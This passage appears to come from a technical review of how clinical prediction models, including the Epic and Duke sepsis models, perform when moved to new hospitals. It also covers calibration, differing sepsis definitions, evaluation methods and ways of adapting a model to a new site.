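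A model can also keep most of its ability to rank patients while getting their risks badly wrong. *External Validation of Clinical Risk Scores and Machine Learning Models* (Erdoğan, Yeşil and colleagues, 2026) describes the PERICARE study of patients having operations other than heart surgery. The researchers used data from 707 patients at one Istanbul hospital to build ten models that predict death, cardiac arrest, heart attack, stroke or heart failure within 30 days. They then tested all ten on 378 patients from another hospital in the city and found AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.74. For comparison, they scored patients at both hospitals with two established measures that neither hospital had developed. The AUROCs of these measures fell from 0.66 at the first hospital to 0.64 at the second, and from 0.63 to 0.58, so the second hospital's patients may have been slightly harder to rank.

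The predicted risks were much too low for the second hospital, where 10.1% of patients had one of these complications, compared with 3.8% at the first. The second hospital had 1.6 to 2.3 times as many cases as predicted, depending on which of the ten models was used. The model with the best AUROC gave no patient there a risk above 7.2%, which is below the hospital's average.

The second hospital's patients were older, with a median age of 72 compared with 65, and 49% had emergency surgery, compared with 16% at the first. Across both hospitals, 12% of emergency patients had a complication, compared with 4% of the others. None of the ten models used urgency as an input. The researchers had considered including it, but the first hospital had only 27 patients with complications and models with many inputs gave unstable results, so they kept only nine inputs. Two patients with identical inputs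 could therefore have different risks, and the second hospital had a much higher proportion of the riskier patients. In the terms of the previous section, leaving out urgency turned a difference in case mix into a change in P(Y|X). AUB-HAS2, a short clinical score that includes emergency surgery, also underestimated risk, but by less than any of the ten models, with a ratio of 1.46.

### Smaller losses

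Sumsion, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records*, had much better results with two Boston hospitals, Massachusetts General and Beth Israel Deaconess. People read 1,400 clinical notes from each hospital and decided whether each note's author said the patient had heart failure. A logistic regression then predicted their answers from diagnosis codes, prescriptions and words in the notes. It had an AUROC of 0.968 when tested on both hospitals together. A version trained only at Beth Israel Deaconess also scored 0.968 at Massachusetts General, while one trained only at Massachusetts General scored 0.927 at Beth Israel Deaconess.

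This task is much easier than forecasting sepsis, because the diagnosis is usually written in the note. The strongest inputs were phrases such as "CHF" (congestive heart failure), which counted towards the diagnosis, and "CHF father", which counted against it because it refers to family history. Doctors in the same city are likely to use the same abbreviations. The result is good evidence that a model can find a recorded diagnosis at a second hospital, but not that it can predict one nobody has made yet.

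Sumsion and colleagues suggest that the two directions differ because of how the hospitals classify heart failure and what their doctors write down. Their data suggest a more specific explanation, which nobody has tested. At Massachusetts General, 48% of the sampled notes from patients with a heart-failure code confirmed the diagnosis, compared with 13% of those from patients without one. At Beth Israel Deaconess the figures were 39% and 30%, so the code was much weaker evidence of the diagnosis. A model trained at Massachusetts General could learn to rely on the codes and then do worse at Beth Israel Deaconess, while a model trained at Beth Israel Deaconess would have to rely on the wording of the notes, which works at both hospitals. The sampling may also have contributed, since the 1,400 notes from Beth Israel Deaconess came from only 428 patients.

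A model can perform worse at a hospital it wasn't trained on, even a neighbouring one. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* (Selder, Witteman and colleagues, 2026) studied two sites of Amsterdam's university medical centre that had separate record systems for most of the study period. Its model estimates the risk that a cardiology outpatient will die or need an unplanned cardiac admission within two years. When the model was trained at one site and tested at the other, the AUROC was 0.737 at one test site and 0.725 at the other. When the training data included other patients from the test site, the AUROCs were 0.786 and 0.748 respectively.

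This comparison is more informative than the usual one because both figures come from the same hospital, so differences between hospitals in how hard patients are to rank largely cancel out. Models trained without local patients scored 0.049 lower at one site and 0.023 lower at the other than models trained on both sites. Some of that gap may come from the combined models having more training data. Selder and colleagues do not count this as formal external validation because both sites belong to one healthcare system.

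The same model can also transfer well for one outcome and badly for another. Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer*, built a neural network from the blood tests of 3,905 people treated at one Munich hospital for ovarian cancer or multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. It predicts which of 162 diagnoses a patient will receive in the next two years. They tested it without changes on MIMIC-IV and on CoMMpass, an American registry of people with myeloma, and grouped the diagnoses to compare them:

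| AUROC | Munich | MIMIC-IV | CoMMpass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Kidney disease | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Metastatic disease | 0.73 | 0.67 | not recorded |
| Myelodysplastic syndromes (bone marrow disorders) | 0.71 | 0.66 | not recorded |
| Bacterial infections | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Fungal infections | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

Lübberstedt and colleagues describe kidney disease and diabetes as the outcomes that transferred best. They did transfer better than infections, but the AUROC for kidney disease still fell by 0.05 to 0.07, more than the average drop in the intensive care review, and the diabetes predictions were already weak in Munich. Fungal infections had the highest AUROC in Munich and the joint lowest in MIMIC-IV, so performance at the training hospital was a poor guide to performance elsewhere.

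The tests the model relied on may explain the pattern. It predicted diabetes mainly from glucose and kidney disease mainly from estimates of kidney filtration, and doctors everywhere use these tests to diagnose the two conditions. Routine blood tests include no such marker for infections. The recorded outcomes may also differ, because Germany and the United States have different rules on when hospitals must code the organism behind an infection, and their payment systems reward different codes. Lübberstedt and colleagues say their data can't separate these coding effects from real differences between patients.

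They also found that an input that seems unnecessary in one dataset can matter in another. Retraining the model without age changed its average AUROC by only 0.004 in Munich but lowered it by 0.024 in CoMMpass. Laboratories calculate kidney filtration partly from age, so in Munich the model could recover much of the same information from the filtration estimates, which CoMMpass does not contain. A team that had tested only in Munich might have dropped age.

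All of these models learned from one or two hospitals. Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018), in *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, instead trained a model on many of the hospitals in eICU. It transferred well to other hospitals in the database, even compared with a model retrained on the new hospital's own data. They also found that a team can reasonably estimate accuracy at a new hospital by leaving whole hospitals out of the training data and testing on those. Training on more hospitals probably helps because it raises the chance that one of them resembles the new hospital, according to *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), which draws on intensive care databases from the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United States. If so, the benefit depends on which hospitals the team includes, and adding American hospitals might do little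 for a model that will be used in Berlin.

### Different patients or a faulty model?

As the previous section described, Azizmalayeri and colleagues sort new patients by how closely they resemble the original ones, to separate a model's faults from differences between patients. Their method can also weight each new patient so that the new group as a whole resembles the original one.

Suppose 20% of patients at the original hospital and 50% at the new one are over 85. At the new hospital, the model's average error is 0.08 for patients over 85 and 0.02 for everyone else, so its overall error is 0.05. To match the original hospital's age mix, each patient over 85 gets a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and each younger patient a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The weighted error is 0.032. If the error at the original hospital was also 0.032, the difference in age explains the whole gap. If it was 0.02, the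 model does worse at the new hospital even with the same age mix.

Real patients differ in many ways at once, so the method uses a general score of similarity in place of age groups:

weight = similarity to the original patients / similarity to the new patients

The similarity scores come from the autoencoders described earlier. The original hospital can share its trained autoencoder without sharing patient records, so the method is practical for people outside that hospital.

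Azizmalayeri and colleagues used data from 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals who had a new heart valve inserted through a catheter. They trained a logistic regression on four hospitals to predict death within 30 days, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each hospital had been the test site. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so a lower score is better.

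Without matching, there was a gap between internal and external results at four of the five hospitals. Matching shrank or removed the gap at three of them, which suggests that the model was sound and the patients were different. The gap persisted at Hospital 5, where 2.7% of patients died, compared with 3.4% at the other four hospitals. Weighting its patients to resemble the others raised the figure only to 2.8%, so patients with similar records were less likely to die there. The method can't determine whether this was because of better care or because the patients were healthier in some unrecorded way.

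The same scores can also help identify the patients for whom a model is unsafe. The researchers sorted each hospital's patients by their similarity to the original patients and found that the error rose as similarity fell. At Hospital 4, it rose gradually and then jumped in the least similar tenth of patients. They suggest that the hospitals that trained this model could keep using it if they flagged very unusual patients and withheld its predictions for them.

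The Brier score depends on how common death is, which complicates this result. A model that gave every patient the hospital's average risk would score 0.026 where 2.7% of patients die and 0.037 where 3.9% do. If unusual patients are also sicker, the model's Brier score for them would be higher even if it suited them just as well. AUROC also differed between similar and dissimilar patients, so the death rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

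Matching also works only on what the records contain, and only if the new hospital has enough patients who resemble the original ones. If the Istanbul researchers had matched their patients on the nine inputs in their models, the predicted risks would probably still have been too low, because urgency was not one of them.

### Limits of the evidence

Researchers have tested many models on the same few sets of patients. Of the 84 studies in the intensive care review that tested models externally, 70 used MIMIC or eICU and 36 used nothing else. The average loss of 0.037 therefore largely reflects moves between one Boston hospital and a particular group of American ones. Rockenschaub and colleagues could not reliably compare losses by data source because only 14 studies used neither database. Repeated use may also make the tests easier than they appear, because a team that already knows which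 measurements eICU contains can choose its model's inputs to match. It couldn't do this for an unknown hospital.

The review's estimate covers only the AUROC, because it was the only measure that nearly all the studies (82 of 84) reported. A study with results like those from Istanbul, where the main problem was calibration, could therefore look like a modest success. Calibration often goes unreported elsewhere too. Huang and colleagues found it in only 15 of their 29 delirium studies.

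Failures may also go unpublished. Rockenschaub and colleagues found no obvious sign of this among the studies that reported an external test, but their check could not detect teams whose model failed at a second hospital and who published only the internal result. Such a paper would look like one of the 488 that reported no external test, and nobody knows how many of the 488 did this. Azam and Singh published their failure partly because they believe negative results are rarely published.

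Finally, hospitals can define the outcome differently, as they did for sepsis in Berlin and probably for infections in the Munich study. The measured loss then includes disagreement about who had the condition as well as the model's errors. Deaths are much less open to interpretation, so if inconsistent definitions caused most of the typical loss, models that predict death should transfer better than the rest. In the intensive care review they did not, and the average loss differed by only 0.003, though the true difference could be about 0.02 in either direction.

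## Models in daily use: sepsis prediction across health systems

Once hospitals have put a model into use, researchers can test it on current patients at many sites, as they have done several times with the Epic Sepsis Model. It is perhaps the most widely used machine-learning model in health care, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). The model runs inside Epic Systems' EHR software and gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The software alerts staff when the score reaches a set threshold.

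### Version 1: the same weights everywhere

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model is a logistic regression with the same weights at every hospital. Epic's own tests at three sites gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and reported an AUROC of only 0.63. The model flagged almost a fifth of patients, and 12% of those flagged had sepsis. It missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

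Malcom explains in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's developers and the Michigan team had measured different things. Epic's developers counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated its onset to when a clinician responded, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and did not credit the model for alarms that came after a clinician had acted.

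Version 1 of the model used antibiotics as an input, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). A doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics could therefore raise the patient's score, and a test that ignored the timing could count the higher score as a correct prediction. Dutta and colleagues describe a later Michigan study in which version 1's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began.

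The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures therefore reflects both a different hospital and a different definition of sepsis. Another hospital, which defined sepsis by diagnosis codes, found an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. This suggests that the definition explains much of the gap, although that hospital also had different patients.

A study of nine hospitals in one network gives a better view of how much the hospital matters. It covered more than 800,000 patient encounters between 2020 and 2022. (An encounter is one visit or stay, so a patient can have several.) Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, obtained the figures for each hospital:

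| Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 4.0% | 0.72 |
| 4.8% | 0.72 |
| 5.2% | 0.66 |
| 6.5% | 0.60 |
| 7.2% | 0.69 |
| 7.7% | 0.69 |
| 8.2% | 0.70 |
| 12.0% | 0.54 |
| 12.1% | 0.56 |

The Epic sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer, according to *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, a summary from IHPI, a health policy institute at the University of Michigan. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in people who are already very ill. That explanation would fit, since a difference in sepsis prevalence alone would not change the AUROC.

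However, the link with the sepsis rate depends heavily on the two hospitals where about 12% of encounters involved sepsis, and the other seven show little pattern. Nine hospitals are also too few to separate the effects of sepsis, multiple illnesses and cancer, which probably tend to be common at the same hospitals.

Patel and colleagues also pooled external tests of Epic's other prediction tools, using 22 studies from 34 sites:

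| Epic tool | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |

Epic's figure was higher for every tool, though only slightly for deterioration. Even for deterioration, a hospital could not count on 0.79, because individual results ranged from 0.63, in a small group of covid-19 patients, to 0.85. The pooled figure for sepsis covers 922,754 encounters, but nine of its 11 results come from the network in the table above and the other two from the University of Michigan.

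### Version 2: trained at each site

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It replaces the regression with gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Epic also changed the definition of sepsis that the model learns to predict to Sepsis-3, the research definition from the Berlin study, which requires a suspected infection and new signs of organ failure.

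A hospital can also train version 2 on its own records. Epic fixes the inputs and the overall design, and the hospital matches each input to its own data and fits the model. Epic recommends training on at least 35,000 encounters. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had trained it locally. They collected the data as the model ran, from when each site switched it on. The University of Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University each contributed one large referral hospital. Emory Healthcare in Atlanta contributed six hospitals of different kinds, and MetroHealth in Cleveland contributed one that mainly serves poorer patients.

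| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

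Version 2 beat version 1 at all four sites, but most of its alarms were still false.

For the second row of the table, Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis within their first hour, before a blood count came back. These patients had no usable score, because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour as unreliable unless a blood count is available. How many patients this affects depends partly on how fast a hospital draws and analyses blood.

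The exclusions make the model's sensitivity look higher than it is in practice. Sensitivity was 60% at both Michigan and Emory, but only among the sepsis cases that remained after the exclusions. At Michigan, 69.9% of cases remained, so the model detected about 42% of all cases. The same calculation gives 54% at Emory.

Wong and colleagues suggest that the AUROC varied because the patients differed. Sepsis that begins before admission is easier to recognise than sepsis that develops during a long hospital stay, and Emory and MetroHealth had more of the first kind. Dutta and colleagues found supporting evidence at Mass General Brigham, where nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States share one locally trained version. Its AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Differences in training can't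 explain this gap, because all three settings used the same trained model.

But they could explain some of the gap between Michigan and MetroHealth, because those two sites used different trained versions. Michigan's lower AUROC could reflect patients whose sepsis was harder to predict, less informative training records, or a poorer match between Epic's inputs and the local data. None of the four sites tested version 2 without local training, so the study can't separate these explanations.

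Version 1 kept running in the background at all four sites with the same weights. Its AUROC still varied considerably, from 0.65 to 0.84, for reasons unrelated to local training. Version 2's range was about half as wide, but local training, the new algorithm or the new definition of sepsis may have narrowed it.

The alarms may also have affected the results. If an alarm prompts a doctor to take a culture and start antibiotics, the patient becomes more likely to meet the definition of sepsis, and the alarm looks correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely. But the sites had already been using version 1's alarms, so their earlier rates may have included the same effect.

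### Why hospitals cannot copy a threshold

Catching 60% of sepsis cases required a score threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases using Emory's threshold, while Emory would have caught more cases using Michigan's but also raised more false alarms.

Dutta and colleagues point out that the sepsis score is not a probability, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Training at each site also produces its own relationship between scores and risk, so a score of 20 can correspond to different risks in Atlanta and Ann Arbor.

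A threshold chosen for one group of patients can fail for another, even with the same trained model. At Mass General Brigham, the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 9 for all encounters but 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department. Those patients were sicker than average, so more of them had raised scores whether or not they developed sepsis. Even at 18, the model would have flagged 36% of them, and about four in five of those alarms would have been false.

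A hospital therefore has to choose a threshold from its own results. This requires running the model for a while and recording its scores without showing them to staff, as Mass General Brigham did.

### What counts as sepsis

Dutta and colleagues used that silent period to score one trained model against three definitions of sepsis. They applied each definition to the same 198,494 encounters at the same hospitals, from March to August 2024, so only the definition changed.

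Researchers often use the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis. SEP-1, from Medicare's quality reporting, requires both organ failure and general signs of inflammation, such as fever or a fast pulse. The Adult Sepsis Event, which the CDC designed for public health surveillance, requires organ failure and a sustained course of antibiotics.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
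| Median time from arrival to onset | 4.1 hours | 5.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The highest and lowest AUROCs differ by 0.09, which is more than twice the average loss in the intensive care review (0.037) and nearly as large as the range across the four health systems. If one hospital had published an AUROC of 0.94 and another 0.85, a reader could easily have concluded that the model transferred badly.

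The model's AUROC was highest for SEP-1, although the hospitals had trained it on Sepsis-3. This may be because SEP-1 relies on signs such as temperature and pulse that the model can read directly from the record, but the study did not test this. Alarms were still more often correct for Sepsis-3. At thresholds that balanced sensitivity and specificity, PPV was about 11% for Sepsis-3, 7% for SEP-1 and 6% for the Adult Sepsis Event. SEP-1 cases were less than half as common as Sepsis-3 cases, which lowers PPV.

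Definitions of sepsis also depend on what clinicians do. Under Sepsis-3, a patient who never has a culture or antibiotics can't count as having sepsis, however ill they are. Two hospitals with identical patients but different testing habits would therefore record different numbers of cases.

Clinicians' actions can also signal to a model that sepsis is already suspected, as happened with version 1. Wong and colleagues tested version 2 for this problem by moving the onset of sepsis back to the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. Its AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, so its predictions reflected more than clinicians' existing suspicions.

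Dutta and colleagues reached the same conclusion, but one of their results doesn't fit it. When they kept only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Precision also rose, which suggests the restriction changed the mix of patients, so the fall in AUROC probably overstates how much the model depended on the orders.

### Counting patients or counting predictions

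A patient who stays for three days receives 288 scores, and researchers have to decide how to use them to evaluate the model. Most use encounter-level evaluation, which takes the patient's highest score before sepsis or discharge. Prediction-level evaluation treats every score as a separate forecast and checks whether sepsis followed within a fixed time, such as four hours.

Suppose a patient's score passes the threshold on Monday morning but soon drops below it, and the patient develops sepsis on Tuesday night. An encounter-level evaluation counts this case as detected, but a prediction-level evaluation with a four-hour limit counts Monday's high scores as false alarms and Tuesday evening's low scores as misses.

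In the study by Wong and colleagues, evaluating the model by individual prediction with a four-hour limit, instead of by encounter, lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.75 at Michigan and from 0.92 to 0.86 at MetroHealth. PPV fell from 13–26% to 2–4%.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a much larger difference. They ran version 2 silently, without local training, on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals in the Boston area. The model's AUROC was 0.86 when they evaluated it by hospitalisation and 0.62 by prediction. The number of false alarms for each correct one rose from 6 to 24.

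They argue that the usual method overstates the model's performance. For patients with sepsis, the method used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which left out any earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis had little time to set off a false alarm, because their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

The AUROC of 0.62 is also well below the prediction-level results of 0.75 to 0.85 at the other four health systems, which used a 12-hour limit. The lack of local training may be one reason. Another is probably that Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged the results. At these hospitals, 72% of sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours, so when all hours are pooled, a model can do well partly by giving higher scores to new arrivals. Comparing patients at the same hour removes that advantage.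 Matching the timing similarly lowered the Boston score of the sepsis model tested in Berlin.

The time limit can change the result as much as the unit does. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied version 1 in two Houston emergency departments, where it raised an alarm in 7,183 encounters. Sepsis began within six hours of the alarm in 550 of them, a PPV of 7.6%. Counting sepsis at any point in the stay raises the number to 2,253 and the PPV to 31.4% for the same alarms. But in half of those 2,253 encounters, the alarm came after sepsis had begun, too late to give early warning.

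The right figure for a hospital depends on how it plans to use the model. Encounter-level results are reasonable if a high score puts a patient on a list for closer observation during the rest of the stay. If each high score interrupts a nurse, prediction-level results better reflect the nurse's experience.

Hospitals often reduce interruptions by silencing the alarm for some hours after it goes off. Wong and colleagues recommend this, and in their simulation an eight-hour silence greatly reduced the number of alarms. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that an early false alarm can silence a later one that would have been correct. Two hospitals that silence alarms differently could therefore get different results from the same model on similar patients.

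### Sepsis Watch in community hospitals

Duke University's hospital system built Sepsis Watch, a neural network that updates its scores every hour, and put it into use in its emergency department. Duke's own account, *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, acknowledged that the team had not shown how well the model would work at other institutions or outside the emergency department.

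Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested the Sepsis Watch model on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments run by Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, and they concluded that the model transfers well with little variation.

These figures are higher than those for either Epic model, and Wong and colleagues say version 2 generally performs worse than Sepsis Watch. However, the setting explains at least part of the difference. Emergency departments see many people with minor problems, who are easy to rank as low risk. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. Version 2's AUROC was 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted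 through the emergency department.

The two models' performance looks much closer when they are compared on more equal terms. Dutta and colleagues cite a study of version 2 in MetroHealth's emergency department that found an AUROC of 0.90, almost the same as Sepsis Watch's lowest result.

The area under the precision-recall curve shows a similar pattern. It is roughly a model's average PPV as the threshold moves from strict to lenient, so easy low-risk patients inflate it less. It was 0.18 to 0.25 for Sepsis Watch at the four Summa sites and 0.24 for version 2 at Mass General Brigham. It rises with the sepsis rate, so it can't be used to tell which model is better either.

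A fair ranking of Epic's and Duke's models would require running both on the same patients, with the same definition of sepsis and the same unit of evaluation. Results differed by 0.09 between definitions at Mass General Brigham and by 0.24 between units of evaluation in the Boston area. Either difference could be larger than any real difference between the two models.

The Summa result is still good evidence that a model can continue to rank emergency patients well outside the institution that built it. It is weaker evidence for patients on wards and in intensive care, where version 2 did worse.

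### How many hospitals check

In the national survey by Chang and colleagues, hospitals reported what share of their predictive models had been evaluated "using data from your hospital or health system". In 2024, 71% of hospitals had checked the accuracy of most or all of their models, up from 63% in 2023. Fewer hospitals, 58%, had continued checking most or all of their models after the models went into use.

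Hospitals differ widely in how many of their models they check. In 2024, 76% of hospitals in larger systems had checked most or all of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. The figure was 80% for customers of the leading EHR company and 52% for customers of all the others. An earlier study, described in Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, found that hospitals using their EHR supplier's models were less likely to test locally than hospitals that had built their own. The hospitals using supplier models also knew less about how those models were made.

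The survey probably overstates how much local validation hospitals do. About half of hospitals responded, and 15% of those with predictive models in 2024 did not know whether anyone had evaluated the models' accuracy. The wording also allows a hospital to answer yes if the test used data from elsewhere in its health system. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across the nine-hospital network, so a good result at one hospital would have been weak evidence that the model worked well at another.

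## Experiments in adapting a model to a new hospital

A hospital that finds a model inaccurate on its own patients can correct the predicted risks, continue training the model on local records, or keep only the design and retrain from scratch. The more extensive changes can fix more kinds of error, but they require more local patients whose outcomes are known.

### Recalibration

The lightest remedy leaves the model alone and corrects its output. The logit of a risk p is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Logistic recalibration replaces each p with a corrected risk p′:

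logit p′ = a + b · logit p

The hospital finds a and b by fitting a logistic regression to its own patients' outcomes, with logit p as the only input. Changing a moves every risk in the same direction, while changing b makes the risks more or less extreme. The earlier correction for prevalence fixes b at 1.

Suppose a model's risks are too extreme at a new hospital and also somewhat too high, and fitting gives a = −0.5 and b = 0.6:

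| Original risk | Original logit | New logit | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.20 | −1.82 | 14% |
| 50% | 0 | −0.50 | 38% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.82 | 69% |

If b is positive, a higher p always gives a higher p′, so recalibration keeps the patients in the same order. It therefore can't change the AUROC, which depends only on that order. A negative b would mean that the model ranks the new hospital's patients backwards. Recalibration could have corrected the average risk in the Istanbul study, where the predictions were far too low, but it could not have improved the sepsis model's ranking of patients, which was much worse in Berlin than in Boston. Even in Istanbul, the predicted risks for emergency patients would probably have stayed too low, because the models didn't account for urgency.

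In *CardioMeta*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) also show, in real data, that calibration can worsen without a change in AUROC. CardioMeta is a neural network that estimates whether a person has diabetes, high blood pressure or cardiovascular disease. Removing its final calibration step left its AUROC at 0.839 but raised the average gap between predicted risks and observed frequencies from 0.024 to 0.055.

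A hospital may need to recalibrate more than once. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), researchers at the software company Dedalus HealthCare and their colleagues built models of delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals. They calibrated the models with Platt scaling, which also fits two numbers, and then tested them on later years up to 2021. The AUROCs did not change significantly, but calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis, though not for kidney injury. The net benefit of acting on the predictions did not change significantly.

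### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues training a model's existing weights on the new hospital's patients, so it can change both how the model ranks patients and the level of risk it predicts.

Hossain and colleagues tried this with two very different populations. They trained CardioMeta on 18,742 people in NHANES, a national health survey of the general US population. The model had to recognise each disease without the measurements that define it, such as blood glucose for diabetes. They then ran it on 42,386 hospital patients in MIMIC-IV, who were older (median age 64 compared with 48) and more likely to have cardiovascular disease (35% compared with 11%).

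The average AUROC for the three diseases was 0.839 on later survey participants and 0.746 on the hospital patients. Limited fine-tuning on hospital records raised the hospital score to 0.812, recovering about 70% of the loss, but that percentage is only a rough guide. The researchers did not report results for a model trained on the hospital records alone, which might have reached 0.812 without the survey data. The survey score may also be too high for a fair comparison, because the survey and the hospital shared only 24 inputs, and a separate experiment with restricted inputs gave 0.821.

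Fine-tuning a model on another hospital's records can work better than fine-tuning it on local ones. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* describes tests of language models on predicting readmission in Boston. Lang1, a clinical model, had an AUROC only 1.2% higher when fine-tuned on Boston records than on New York records. Llama-3.2-1B, a general model, had an AUROC 2.5% higher with the New York records. The researchers think this is because New York had more labelled examples.

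### Local retraining and training on many hospitals

A hospital can also discard the weights and train the same design on its own records, as hospitals do with version 2 of Epic's sepsis model. The Dedalus researchers did this too. They used one automated pipeline to produce six models, one for each condition at each of the two hospitals, and shared no weights between the hospitals.

Retraining from scratch loses what the original model learned elsewhere, but this may matter little to a hospital with plenty of data. In *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* (2026), researchers moved models between intensive care datasets and fine-tuned them on either 10% or all of the new site's training data. With all of the data, the transferred models came close to the accuracy of models trained only at the new site, but had no clear advantage over them.

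Another approach is to train on data from many hospitals from the start. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (Burkhart, Solo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps a hospital that already has its own data. The study used 122,251 intensive care admissions from the University of Chicago, Northwestern Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and predicted 12 outcomes after the first day, including death and ventilator use. Pooling all three datasets raised the average AUROC of gradient-boosted trees by only 0.002 over local training alone. For a neural network that learned from sequences of events, the average rose from 0.810 to 0.816.

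The outside data helped most when local data were scarce. A network trained at the other two institutions generally beat a local one until the local one had about 3,000 training examples, though that number varied. This is compatible with the earlier finding that models trained on many hospitals in eICU transfer well, because that finding concerned hospitals that had contributed no data. Burkhart and colleagues suggest that records from elsewhere can be irrelevant to a particular hospital or conflict with its own. Giving more weight to outside patients who resemble the local ones might reduce this problem.

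Privacy concerns often prevent hospitals from pooling their records. In federated learning, each hospital instead trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends only the weights to a central server, which averages them and returns the result for another round. In this study, the averaged network's AUROC was 0.010 to 0.024 lower than that of a network trained on pooled records, and it barely improved after five to ten rounds. The averaged network did not consistently beat networks trained on each institution's full local data.

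### Foundation models for health records

A foundation model is a large model that developers pretrain on broad data and then reuse for many tasks. For health records, pretraining usually means predicting the next event in a patient's history. The developers first convert each record into a sequence of tokens, which are entries in a fixed list. An emergency patient's record might begin like this:

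age 70–79 → emergency admission → lactate ordered → lactate in the highest tenth → transfer to intensive care

Burkhart and colleagues sorted each kind of numerical measurement into ten equal groups, based on the values in the Boston training data, and gave each group its own token.

At each point in the sequence, the model gives every token in the list a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average of this loss:

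loss = −ln P(actual next token | all earlier tokens)

The loss is 1.61 if the model gave the actual next event a probability of 20%, and 0.69 if it gave 50%. The next event in the record serves as the answer, so nobody has to label the patients' outcomes.

After pretraining, the model can turn a patient's history into a list of internal numbers that summarises it. A new hospital can use the model in several ways, and they require very different amounts of local work:

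- **Frozen:** the hospital changes nothing and uses a finished predictor from elsewhere.
- **Probed:** the foundation model stays frozen, but the hospital fits a small classifier, usually a logistic regression, that predicts its own patients' outcomes from the internal numbers.
- **Fine-tuned:** the hospital also changes the foundation model's weights, using patients with known outcomes.
- **Given continued pretraining:** the hospital changes the weights by having the model predict next events in local records, which requires no outcome labels.

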